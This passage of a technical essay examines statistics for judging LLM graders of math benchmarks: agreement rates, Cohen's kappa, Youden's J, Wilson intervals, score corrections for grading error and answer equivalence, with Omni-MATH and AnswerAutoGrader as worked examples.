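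A grader needs information from outside the answer key to produce correctness labels. Feng and colleagues tested this on 26 factually correct answers marked wrong against the references. On a scale from 0 to 1, model graders that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3, while graders that also received facts from a search gave them 0.65 to 0.78. For the mn − 1 problem, a few lines of arithmetic on (9, 2) would have supplied the needed information.

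For many purposes, a match with the answer key is still enough when the problem's text determines a single answer and someone has checked the key independently. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* tries to meet the first condition by excluding problems that depend on a figure or have a family of solutions as their answer. Its stated reason is that such problems would lower every method's score by the same amount and would test the grader more than the methods.

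Wrong reference answers lower a strong solver's score more than a weak solver's, because the strong solver answers more of those problems correctly. Suppose that 1% of the references are wrong, that a correct answer never matches a wrong reference, and that the grading is otherwise perfect. If a solver truly solves 30% of the problems, about one in 230 of its rejected answers is correct, compared with about one in six if it truly solves 95%. The three solvers in the 2024 test were close to the 30% case, so a few wrong references would hardly have affected their scores, and it was reasonable to collect matching labels.

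## How agreement with human labels is measured

The 98% reported for GPT-4o is the percentage of its verdicts that matched the human annotators'. This is the simplest of several statistics researchers use to compare a grader with people. Each leaves something out, so a grader can do well on one and badly on another.

### The two-by-two table

When a grader and a person each mark an answer right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes. All the usual agreement statistics can be computed from a table counting them. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) includes such a table for AnswerAutoGrader, which marks answers to a Google DeepMind collection of 400 olympiad problems. The grader is Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to extract the solver's final answer and compare it with the reference answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, so its results don't carry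 over to GPT-4o, but the table is unusually complete. It covers 800 answers from two solvers, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro itself.

| | Grader: correct | Grader: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human: correct | 517 true positives (TP) | 8 false negatives (FN) |
| Human: wrong | 1 false positive (FP) | 274 true negatives (TN) |

Three statistics follow directly from the table:

- Percentage agreement is (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 791/800, or 98.9%.
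- The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the grader rejected, FN / (TP + FN) = 8/525, or 1.5%.
- The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepted, FP / (FP + TN) = 1/275, or 0.4%.

Percentage agreement does not show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. In eight of its nine errors, AnswerAutoGrader marked a correct answer as wrong. It accepted 518 answers and the experts accepted 525, so the two solvers' combined score was 64.8% instead of 65.6%.

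Luong and colleagues describe the 98.9% as accuracy "on the positive (correct) class", but it is the figure for all 800 answers. The grader was right on 517 of the 525 correct answers, or 98.5%. The mistake is harmless here because the two figures are close, but they can differ widely for other graders. A grader that rejects every answer has zero accuracy on the correct ones, however high its overall agreement.

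### Base rates and Cohen's kappa

The *base rate* is the share of answers that are correct. When it is low, a grader that rejects everything still agrees with people most of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned verdicts at random while keeping their usual proportion of "correct" ones. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

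In the AnswerAutoGrader test, the experts marked 65.6% of the answers correct and the grader marked 64.8% correct. By chance, both would mark 0.656 × 0.648 = 42.5% of answers correct and 0.344 × 0.353 = 12.1% wrong, so the expected agreement is 54.6%. The observed agreement was 98.9%, which gives a kappa of (0.989 − 0.546) / (1 − 0.546), or about 0.975.

GPT-4o's kappa on Omni-MATH can only be roughly estimated, because Gao and colleagues published no two-by-two table of its verdicts against the students' labels. The solvers' benchmark scores suggest that about 30 of the 100 answers were correct. If each grader also accepted about 30, the agreement expected by chance would be 0.3² + 0.7² = 58%. GPT-4o's 98% agreement would then give a kappa of about 0.95, Omni-Judge's 86% about 0.67, and the students' 97% agreement with each other about 0.93. GPT-4o's agreement remains very high after correcting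 for chance, but Omni-Judge's looks much less impressive, since rejecting every answer would have scored about 70%.

The same agreement percentages give different kappas at other base rates. The table again assumes that the grader and the human annotators accept equal shares of the answers.

| Answers that are correct | Agreement from always giving the commoner verdict | Kappa at 98% agreement | Kappa at 86% agreement |
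|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.89 | 0.22 |

The last row matters because the best current models solve about 90% of Omni-MATH. A grader that accepted every answer from one of these models would agree with human annotators about 90% of the time.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a more extreme example with real data. Two examiners each rated the same 60 eyes "yes" or "no" and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. They agreed on "yes" for 52 eyes and on "no" for one, and kappa was only 0.18. The article then rearranged the data so that the 53 agreements split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", and kappa rose to 0.77. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox.

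Researchers disagree about whether kappa is suitable for comparing a grader with human labels. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that it is not. Kappa was designed for two fallible raters, and they consider its correction for chance irrelevant when one set of labels is the truth. They also object that kappa changes with the share of correct answers even when the grader's error rates stay the same. For example, a grader that wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 5% of wrong ones always agrees with people 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0.90 when half the answers are correct and 0.76 when a tenth are.

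Kappa is not a reliable way to compare graders across test sets, because a grader with a kappa of 0.76 on one benchmark may be better than a grader with 0.85 on another. Within a single test set, though, a grader that does little more than give the more common verdict will have a low kappa, even if its percentage agreement is high.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, show how far percentage agreement and kappa can diverge for GPT-4o. They had 21 models choose the better of two responses, which is a different task from comparing an answer with a key. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons labelled for objective correctness, GPT-4o agreed with 66.7% of the labels and had a kappa of 0.31. Random guessing would match about half the labels, so 66.7% is a modest result. On the older MT-Bench, the figures were 83.2% and 0.45, but part of the gap between them arises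 because the percentage excludes comparisons that people called a tie.

### F1 and Youden's J

Many papers on graders report F1, which combines two other figures. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that were correct, TP / (TP + FP), and *recall* is the share of correct answers that the grader accepted, TP / (TP + FN). F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

AnswerAutoGrader has a precision of 99.8%, a recall of 98.5% and an F1 of 0.991.

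F1 doesn't count true negatives. If the 274 wrong answers that AnswerAutoGrader rejected were removed from the test, its F1 would still be 0.991, even though it would have accepted the only wrong answer left. F1 also depends on which verdict the researcher calls positive. Counting "wrong" as positive changes AnswerAutoGrader's F1 to 0.984. And when 90% of answers are correct, a grader that accepts everything has a high F1, 0.95, but a kappa of 0.

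Collot and colleagues recommend Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing that uses only the two error rates:

J = 1 − false negative rate − false positive rate

J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. It doesn't depend on the base rate, because the error rates are calculated separately for correct and wrong answers. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the grader's accuracies on correct and on wrong answers, is (J + 1) / 2, so it carries the same information. AnswerAutoGrader's J is 0.981 and its balanced accuracy is 99.1%.

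The missing Omni-MATH table matters more for J than for kappa. Suppose again that 30 of the 100 answers were correct. GPT-4o's J is high whichever way its two errors fell: 0.93 if both were false negatives and 0.97 if both were false positives. Omni-Judge's 14 errors leave a much wider range. Its J is 0.53 if it rejected 14 of the 30 correct answers and 0.80 if it accepted 14 of the 70 wrong ones, with corresponding kappas of 0.62 and 0.71. Both cases give 86% agreement, so a researcher who wants to use Omni-Judge as a cheap substitute can't tell from that figure which kind of error to expect.

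Using J can also change which of two graders looks better. Collot and colleagues describe two graders that look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which contain one. The first catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless responses, compared with 57% and 8% for the second. The second has higher accuracy and F1, mostly because harmless responses are so common, but the first has a higher J (0.61 versus 0.49).

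In 100,000 simulated cases, a researcher had to pick which of three graders would rank five models best. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best grader 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. However, each grader's error rates were the same for all five models, which is the condition under which balanced accuracy works best.

### Grades from 0 to 7

IMO markers give each solution a whole number of points from 0 to 7. Ordinary kappa treats a 6 in place of a 7 as just as bad as a 0 in place of a 7. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, give the formula as

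QWK = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

where Oᵢⱼ is the number of solutions to which one rater gave i points and the other gave j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. A disagreement of seven points has weight 1 and a disagreement of one point has weight 1/49, so a single 0 in place of a 7 costs as much as 49 one-point differences.

In a hypothetical example, a person grades ten proofs, giving 0 to five and 7 to the other five. One grader gives 1 to each of the first five and 6 to each of the others, so it never matches the human grade. A second grader matches nine of the ten grades but gives 0 to a proof the person gave 7. The first grader's quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 0.95 and the second's is 0.80. QWK is the right choice if a large mistake is much worse than many small ones, but it is misleading if the benchmark counts only solutions with full marks, since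 the first grader gave full marks to none of the proofs.

Researchers often report Pearson's correlation coefficient as well. With hᵢ for the human grades, gᵢ for the grader's, and h̄ and ḡ for their averages, it is

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(gᵢ − ḡ) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)²]

Correlation measures whether the two sets of grades rise and fall together linearly. A constant difference doesn't affect it, so a grader that gives every solution two points too many still has a correlation of 1. A compressed scale doesn't affect it either, so the grader in the example that gave only 1s and 6s also has a correlation of 1.

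Two graders can appear to agree closely or only moderately, depending on the statistic. Ospanov and colleagues had two annotators grade 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, after inserting errors into the solutions. The annotators gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and came within one point of each other on 85%. Their grades differed by 0.62 points on average, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.76 and a correlation of 0.89. To support a claim that a model grades "as well as a human", a paper therefore has to use the same statistic for the model's agreement with human graders and for human graders' agreement with each other.

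High correlation with human scores doesn't establish agreement with them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 model graders, first by their correlation with human scores and then by kappa, using the average kappa between human annotators (0.80) as the standard. Thirty-six graders reached a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 made the top tier after the kappa test.

### From single verdicts to rankings

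Benchmark users seldom care about one verdict. They want to know a solver's score, or which of two solvers is better, and grading errors affect these in a predictable way. If a solver's true score is θ, the score the grader reports will on average be

reported score = θ × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − θ) × false positive rate

Weak solvers give many wrong answers, so false positives tend to raise their scores. Strong solvers give many correct ones and lose more to false negatives. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving the equation for θ to recover the true score:

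θ = (reported score − false positive rate) / J

Google's best system, a version of Gemini Deep Think, scored 80.0% when graded by AnswerAutoGrader, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 73.1%. If the grader's error rates on the 800 checked answers also hold for these two solvers, their true scores are about 81.2% and 74.1%, and the gap between them hardly changes.

The gap is so stable because the false positive rate cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains, as Collot and colleagues point out, is

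reported gap = J × true gap

If a grader's error rates are the same for every solver, a grader with a J of 0.8 shrinks every gap between solvers by a fifth but keeps their order, apart from chance variation. Such a grader can still get a tenth of its individual verdicts wrong.

Suppose two solvers, X and Y, each attempt 1,000 problems, and X answers 550 correctly and Y 500. An even-handed grader misjudges 10% of answers, regardless of whether they are correct or who wrote them. It rejects 55 of X's correct answers and accepts 45 of X's wrong ones, and it makes 50 errors of each kind with Y. A lopsided grader makes only one kind of mistake, rejecting 60 of X's correct answers because X writes them in an unusual form.

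| | Truly correct | Accepted by the even-handed grader | Accepted by the lopsided grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver X | 550 | 540 | 490 |
| Solver Y | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong verdicts in 2,000 | | 200 | 60 |
| Agreement with people | | 90% | 97% |

The grader biased against X has much higher agreement with the human labels, but it ranks the solvers in the wrong order. A larger benchmark wouldn't correct the ranking, because the bias stays the same size as the number of problems grows, even though random errors tend to even out.

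Real graders have ranked two models in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test. On biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points better, but two graders put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind because both underestimated Gemma and overestimated Qwen. On mathematics, Gemma was 0.3 points better, but the graders put it 4.6 and 3.8 points behind.

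The correction formula made the comparison less accurate when Fiedler applied the same error rates to both solvers. On biology, it moved Gemma from about 12 points behind to 33 under one grader and 22 under the other. Correcting a comparison therefore requires human labels for each solver's answers. The graders in this study were poor, with a J between 0.09 and 0.67. GPT-4o is unlikely to cause errors of this size when it has a reliable answer key, but a much smaller bias can still reverse a close result.

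Correlation between human and automatic average scores for each solver is the usual evidence that a grader ranks solvers well, but it hides even more grading errors than correlation on single answers. Luong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between these averages for 14 solvers on their easier set of proofs. In a separate test without reference solutions, however, no model put more than 54% of individual proofs in the correct category out of four. They attribute the contrast partly to the missing reference solutions and partly to averaging over 30 problems, which smooths out individual errors. A wide spread of abilities among solvers also raises the correlation. If some solvers score 10% and others 90%, even a crude grader will produce a high correlation, but it may be unable to separate two solvers at 60% and 62%.

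The 98% figure for Omni-MATH limits how much grading errors can change the ranking. If GPT-4o is wrong on 2% of each solver's answers, each score can be off by at most two points and the gap between two solvers by at most four. Errors therefore cannot reverse the order of two solvers whose true or reported scores differ by more than four points. On this assumption, the order of o1-mini and o1-preview, which are eight points apart, is safe. The order in the middle of the table is less certain, since nine models score between 24.2% and 36.2% and all neighbours are less than three points apart. Reversing the larger of these gaps would take an unlikely pattern of errors, but 100 pooled answers from three solvers cannot rule out a bias big enough to reverse the smaller ones.

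## How much one hundred labelled answers can show

GPT-4o disagreed with the students on two of 100 answers. With a different 100 answers, the count could easily have been zero or five. This chance variation, called *sampling error*, is large in a test of this size. A grader that agrees with people on only 95% of all answers would still match at least 98 labels in about 12% of such tests.

### The Wilson interval

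Researchers usually express sampling error as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula uses the normal approximation, which treats the observed percentage as if it followed a bell curve around the true one:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the observed agreement and n is the number of answers. If a grader agrees with the human annotators on 98 of 100 answers, the formula gives a range of 95.3% to 100.7%, and the upper limit is impossible because agreement can't exceed 100%.

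The impossible upper limit comes from a worse problem, which is that the formula estimates the spread from the observed percentage, so a lucky sample also looks precise. If GPT-4o's true agreement were 98%, about 13% of tests with 100 answers would produce no disagreements at all. In those tests the square root would be zero, and the interval would be a single point at 100%. Mostly because of these cases, the supposed 95% interval would contain the true value in only 87% of tests.

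Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same weakness in simulated benchmark scores. They spread the true scores evenly between 0 and 100%, and with 100 questions the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, does recommend the normal formula, but for evaluations with a large number of questions. For small ones, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

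(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson method tests each possible true percentage by calculating how many standard errors separate it from the observed result, using the standard error that percentage would produce. If GPT-4o's true agreement were 93.0%, the standard error would be 2.55 points, and the observed 98% would be 1.96 standard errors higher. That is the largest gap a 95% interval allows, so 93.0% is the lower limit. In the example with a true agreement of 98%, the Wilson interval would contain the true value in 95% of tests, as it should.

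| Grader | Agreement with people | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 of 100 | 95.3–100.7% | 93.0–99.4% |
| Omni-Judge | 86 of 100 | 79.2–92.8% | 77.9–91.5% |
| AnswerAutoGrader | 791 of 800 | 98.1–99.6% | 97.9–99.4% |

A Bayesian interval that starts with every percentage equally likely is also 93.0% to 99.4% for GPT-4o, so the two recommended methods give the same result here.

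If the 100 answers are typical, GPT-4o would make between about 24 and 310 wrong verdicts when grading one solver on all 4,428 problems, with a best estimate of 89. At the upper end, 7% of verdicts would be wrong. That could shift a solver's score by up to seven points and the gap between two solvers by up to fourteen, which is more than the eight points between o1-mini and o1-preview. To reverse the order of those two, GPT-4o would have to make nearly all its errors against one and in favour of the other. This is very unlikely, but the error range from a sample of 100 doesn't rule it out on its own.

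The sample is large enough to show that GPT-4o grades better than Omni-Judge. Both graders marked the same answers, and Miller advises analysing the differences item by item in such cases, because this removes the variation the graders share. GPT-4o was right and Omni-Judge wrong on 12 to 14 answers, and the reverse happened on at most two. Even in the case less favourable to GPT-4o, the interval for its advantage is roughly 4.5 to 19.5 points.

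It is much harder to tell whether GPT-4o agrees with the students as well as they agree with each other. The students initially agreed on 97 of 100 answers, which gives a Wilson interval of 91.5% to 99.0%, nearly the same as GPT-4o's.

### False negatives and false positives

The 100 answers provide even less information about each type of error. False negatives can occur only among correct answers, and the sample probably contained about 31 correct answers, judging by the three solvers' average score. The table shows the possible error rates on this assumption, with Wilson intervals in brackets.

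| GPT-4o's two errors | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both false negatives | 6.5% (1.8–20.7%) | 0% (0–5.3%) |
| One of each | 3.2% (0.6–16.2%) | 1.4% (0.3–7.8%) |
| Both false positives | 0% (0–11.0%) | 2.9% (0.8–10.0%) |

In the first case, the data are compatible with a grader that rejects anywhere from about 2% to about 20% of correct answers. The upper limit depends on the assumption that the sample contained 31 correct answers. It would be 25% with 25 correct answers and 16.5% with 40.

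With a false negative rate of 20% and no false positives, a solver that truly solved 90% of the problems would score only 72%.

### Small groups, uneven samples and repeated problems

Gao and colleagues chose the sample to represent every difficulty level, but they don't report agreement for each level. Even if they had, the groups would be too small to show whether GPT-4o grades hard problems as well as easy ones. The table shows the intervals for groups of equal size, first if neither error fell in the group and then if both did.

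| Group | Size | No errors | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solver of three | 33 | 90–100% | 80–98% |
| One difficulty tier of four | 25 | 87–100% | 75–98% |
| One difficulty level of ten | 10 | 72–100% | 49–94% |

With ten answers per level, a grader that gets a quarter of level 9 answers wrong could still grade all ten in the sample correctly.

Grading may become less reliable as problems get harder. When Ballon and colleagues compared Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini, the choice of grader mattered most in the hardest of four difficulty tiers. For three of their five solvers, Omni-Judge's score was about 3 points lower than GPT-5 mini's on the easiest problems and 7 to 12 points lower on the hardest. We can't tell from this how GPT-4o would behave, but it makes a single average across all difficulties less informative.

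Representing every level has a further cost when some levels are rare. Level 10 contains just 16 of the 4,428 problems, or 0.4%. Ten answers from that level would make up 10% of the sample, about 28 times their share of the benchmark. To estimate agreement over the whole benchmark, one has to calculate it separately for each level and then average the results using the benchmark's proportions:

agreement = W₁a₁ + W₂a₂ + … + W₁₀a₁₀

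where Wᵢ is the share of the benchmark at level i and aᵢ is the agreement there. If GPT-4o made one error among ten level 10 answers, the error would take a full point off the raw figure but only 0.04 points off the weighted one. An error at a common level could count for more than a point.

Gao and colleagues report the raw 98 out of 100 and describe no weighting. They may not have needed any, because they write in the appendix that they sampled the answers "according to difficulty", a phrase they use in another experiment for a sample that matches the benchmark's difficulty distribution. But a strictly proportional sample of 100 would usually have contained no level 10 problems, so they probably had to depart at least slightly from the benchmark's proportions to include every level.

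The 100 answers were all to different questions, which avoids a common problem. Annotators who label several solvers' answers to one question need to understand it only once, but if the reference answer is hard to compare with anything, a grader may misjudge all of those answers for the same reason. Miller warns against treating such answers as independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

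The usual measure of this loss is the *design effect*. If each problem contributes m answers and the results for two answers to the same problem have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with a small language model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school word problems from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, it was 9.2 points. Confidence intervals that ignored the templates were about equally wide in both cases, so with 10 templates the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

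Grading errors are probably less correlated than a solver's results on near-identical problems, but their correlation can still affect Luong and colleagues' check of AnswerAutoGrader. That check apparently used two answers to each of 400 problems, 800 in all. If the grader's errors always came in pairs, the check would be only as informative as 400 independent answers, and the interval would widen slightly, from 97.9–99.4% to 97.3–99.5%. A set of 100 answers made up of ten to each of ten problems would be a much worse design.

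### Correcting a score for grading errors

The formula for recovering a solver's true score can also use *sensitivity* (1 minus the false negative rate) and *specificity* (1 minus the false positive rate):

true score = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

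GPT-4o had an observed score of 30.5% as a solver. If both errors in the sample were false negatives, its sensitivity as a grader was 29/31, or 0.935, and its specificity was 1. The corrected score is then (0.305 + 1 − 1) / (0.935 + 1 − 1) = 32.6%. If both were false positives, its sensitivity was 1 and its specificity was 67/69, or 0.971, so the corrected score is (0.305 + 0.971 − 1) / (1 + 0.971 − 1) = 28.4%. With one error of each kind, the effects cancel and the score stays at 30.5%.

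The correction is itself uncertain because the error rates come from so few labels. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed score on n problems and θ is the corrected score. The specificity q₀ comes from m₀ answers labelled wrong, and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ answers labelled correct. The interval also includes a small-sample adjustment, similar in purpose to Wilson's. The next table gives this interval for GPT-4o's score and adds the corrected score for o1-mini, whose observed score was 60.54%.

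| GPT-4o's two grading errors | Corrected score, GPT-4o | 95% interval | Corrected score, o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both false negatives | 32.6% | 28.7–37.4% | 64.7% |
| One of each | 30.5% | 26.3–34.9% | 62.0% |
| Both false positives | 28.4% | 23.9–32.5% | 59.4% |

With a perfect grader, a score of 30.5% on 4,428 problems would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Allowing for the uncertainty about GPT-4o's grading triples that to more than 4 points. Nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from the 100 labels, so adding a few hundred labels would narrow the margin far more than adding thousands of problems, which would hardly change it.

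Correcting the score may therefore not be worthwhile with so few labels. In these three cases, the correction moves GPT-4o's score by about two points at most, no more than the standard error it introduces. Fiedler cites a similar result from veterinary statistics, where a corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the raw one. The raw score with the wider interval would be more informative than a corrected score alone.

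The human labels still give a more precise score with GPT-4o's grades than without them. With 100 human labels alone, the margin of error for a solver scoring 30.5% would be about 9 points. Lee and colleagues derived when corrected grades from a model are more precise than human labels alone. If the model is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, it must grade at least 85% of them correctly to help at all, and at 85% it helps only for solvers that score near 50%. At 98% accuracy, it helps for nearly any score. Omni-Judge's accuracy is 86%, so it helps only for scores between about 37% and 63%. Most of the solvers in Omni-MATH score outside that range, and for them a corrected Omni-Judge score would be no more precise than a hundred human labels.

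A simpler correction underlies a family of methods called *prediction-powered inference*. It adds the average difference between the human and model verdicts in the labelled sample to the grader's score on all the answers. If GPT-4o wrongly rejected two of 100 answers, the correction is +2 points, giving 32.5%. If it wrongly accepted two, the result is 28.5%. For GPT-4o's own score, this method gives almost the same result as the other formula.

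The two methods give different results when the labelled answers come from solvers of different strength. With two false negatives, the simple method would add 2 points to o1-mini's score, but the sensitivity formula adds 4, because o1-mini has about twice as many correct answers that GPT-4o could wrongly reject. Lee and colleagues prefer the sensitivity formula because it remains valid when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the grader's two error rates stay the same.

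That condition did not hold in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen on biology questions. In simulations of the same problem, the shared correction eventually did worse than no correction as the difference between solvers grew. PPI++, a refined version of the prediction-powered method that uses separate labels for each solver, stayed reliable. The simulated graders were far worse than GPT-4o appears to be, and the resulting error is small when J is close to 1. But the human-labelled sample contains no answers from o1-mini, so the last column of the table depends entirely on the assumption that GPT-4o grades o1-mini's answers as accurately as those of the three weaker solvers.

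Under Fiedler's checklist, a report should give the sensitivity, specificity and J, each with an interval, and the difference in J between solvers if it compares them. It should also state whether its authors corrected the scores and what sources of randomness the intervals cover. Gao and colleagues give the size of their human-labelled sample and the overall agreement, which are enough to reconstruct only the first interval in this section.

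### How many labels would be enough

The number of labels needed for a margin of d is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Measuring 98% agreement with a margin of one percentage point requires 3.84 × 0.98 × 0.02 / 0.01², or about 750 labelled answers. A margin of half a point requires four times as many, about 3,000. For a grader with 86% agreement, a one-point margin requires about 4,600, because its errors are more common and so their number varies more between samples.

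These figures are for overall agreement. Estimating a false negative rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 correct answers. Solvers that get 31% right would have to produce about 2,400 answers to yield that many. A solver that gets 90% right would need only 840, but few of those would be wrong, leaving little data for estimating the false positive rate.

The best mix depends on the score to be corrected. For an accurate grader, Lee and colleagues recommend labelling wrong and correct answers in roughly the ratio

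m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √κ

where κ is the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate. If the two rates are equal and the observed score is 30.5%, the ratio is about 2.3 wrong answers for each correct one. The Omni-MATH sample probably had 69 wrong answers and 31 correct ones, which is almost exactly that. For a solver that scores 90%, the ratio reverses to nine correct answers for each wrong one. A sample that suits the solvers of 2024 is therefore badly balanced for the best current ones.

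Labelling 750 answers twice, as the students did with their 100, would take about 25 hours at one minute per label. That is a small amount of work for a paper in which GPT-4o graded 66,000 answers.

Few researchers seem to do this calculation in advance. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports that studies often compare human and model ratings on a convenience sample of benchmark items and usually do not justify its size. The paper gives formulas for choosing the numbers of human and model ratings together before a study begins.

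*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests at least 30 human labels for each condition, on randomly chosen items, and says to tune the grader on separate data. Even if a grader matched all 30 labels, the Wilson interval for its agreement rate would still extend down to 89%.

### A program as the second grader

The comparison between GPT-4o and a rule-based program on o1-mini's answers covers 44 times as many answers as the students labelled. The program accepted 66 answers that GPT-4o did not, including the 30 that the program had failed to read.

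Gao and colleagues divide the 66 by all 4,428 answers and conclude that fewer than 2% of cases suggest mistakes by GPT-4o. This is close to the 2% error rate in the human test but measures something different. GPT-4o can wrongly reject only correct answers, so the better figure is the share of properly matched answers that it rejected, which is 1.7%. The interval around that figure, 1.2% to 2.4%, is far narrower than 100 labels could give.

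The precision applies only to answers that a program can match, which are easy to grade for a model that has the reference answer. The harder false negatives would be among the 1,764 answers that both graders rejected, and no one reports checking these by hand. Assuming that the answers only GPT-4o accepted were right, its overall false negative rate would be about 5% if 100 of the 1,764 were correct, and over 11% if 300 were.

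Annotators could narrow this range considerably by labelling a random 100 of the 1,764 answers. If they found no correct answers, the upper Wilson limit would be about 65 correct answers in the whole group, and the overall false negative rate would be below 4%, on the same assumption. They could also estimate the number of false positives by labelling a second sample, from the 545 answers that only GPT-4o accepted.

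Gao and colleagues used the comparison to build Omni-MATH-Rule. They removed the 611 problems with conflicting verdicts, then used text patterns to remove problems whose answers were free text, functions or other complicated formats. This left 2,925 problems. Two doctoral students then judged whether a program could grade each one. They agreed on 2,869, and the final subset has 2,821 problems. Models' scores on this subset under rule-based grading are close to their scores on the full benchmark when GPT-4o grades.

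| Solver | Rules, 2,821 problems | GPT-4o, 4,428 problems | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 62.2% | 60.5% | +1.7 |
| o1-preview | 51.7% | 52.6% | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-72b | 35.7% | 36.2% | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7b | 32.3% | 33.2% | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 30.5% | −1.3 |
| NuminaMATH-72B | 27.1% | 28.5% | −1.4 |
| DeepSeekMATH-7b | 14.9% | 16.1% | −1.2 |

The match makes a very large grading bias unlikely, unless a difference in difficulty between the two sets of problems hides it. Smaller biases could still be present, because false positives and false negatives offset each other in a total.

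o1-mini is the only solver that scores higher under rules, and the way the subset was built may explain this. Setting aside the conflicts removed every problem on which the program had rejected an o1-mini answer that GPT-4o accepted. The other six solvers had no such protection, so the program could still reject their correct answers for being in an unexpected form.

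## Correct answers written in a different form

Two answers are *equivalent* if they describe the same number, function or set in the context of the problem. For example, "m ≠ 1" and "m ≥ 2" are different conditions on real numbers but the same condition on positive integers. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines equivalence relative to the problem, although it treats the problem text as an optional input to the grader.

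### Kinds of equivalence

The table lists common kinds of difference, roughly in order of how much mathematics a grader needs to see past them.

| Difference | Reference answer | Solver's answer | What the grader has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notation or order | x ≥ 2 | [2, ∞) | Read both notations |
| Unsimplified expression | 1/2 + √93/6 | (3 + √93)/6 | Put both over one denominator |
| Units | 10 | $10.00 | Decide whether the unit changes the answer |
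| Condition implied by the problem | m ≠ 1 | m ≥ 2 | Recall that m is a positive integer |
| Closed form against a sum | Σ min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) | ⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉ | Prove an identity for every n |
| Another description of a set | All pairs with m² + n² = 5(mn − 1) | Neighbouring terms of certain sequences | Prove that each description covers the other |

The last row comes from the problem about mn − 1 dividing m² + n². GPT-5 gave its answer both as an equation and as a rule for generating sequences such as 1, 2, 9, 43. Checking that neighbouring terms satisfy the equation is easy, but proving that it has no other solutions, apart from swapping the two numbers, requires the full descent argument that solves the problem.

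GPT-4o's two published successes on Omni-MATH are much simpler. It only had to compare two lists for the reordered quadruples, and it needed one fact from the problem for "m ≥ 2", so neither case shows whether it can verify an identity.

An answer can also be equivalent to the correct one and still be wrong. For example, x² − 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1), but it doesn't answer "factor x² − 1". *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists this among more than 30 recurring patterns of grading error: models and programs accept any equivalent formula, even when the task is to simplify one. Another pattern involves reference answers that list several possibilities. Any one of them is correct if the problem asks for an example, but the solver has to give the whole list if it asks for all solutions, as olympiad problems often do. The reference answer may look the same in both cases, so a grader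 has to read the problem to know which rule applies.

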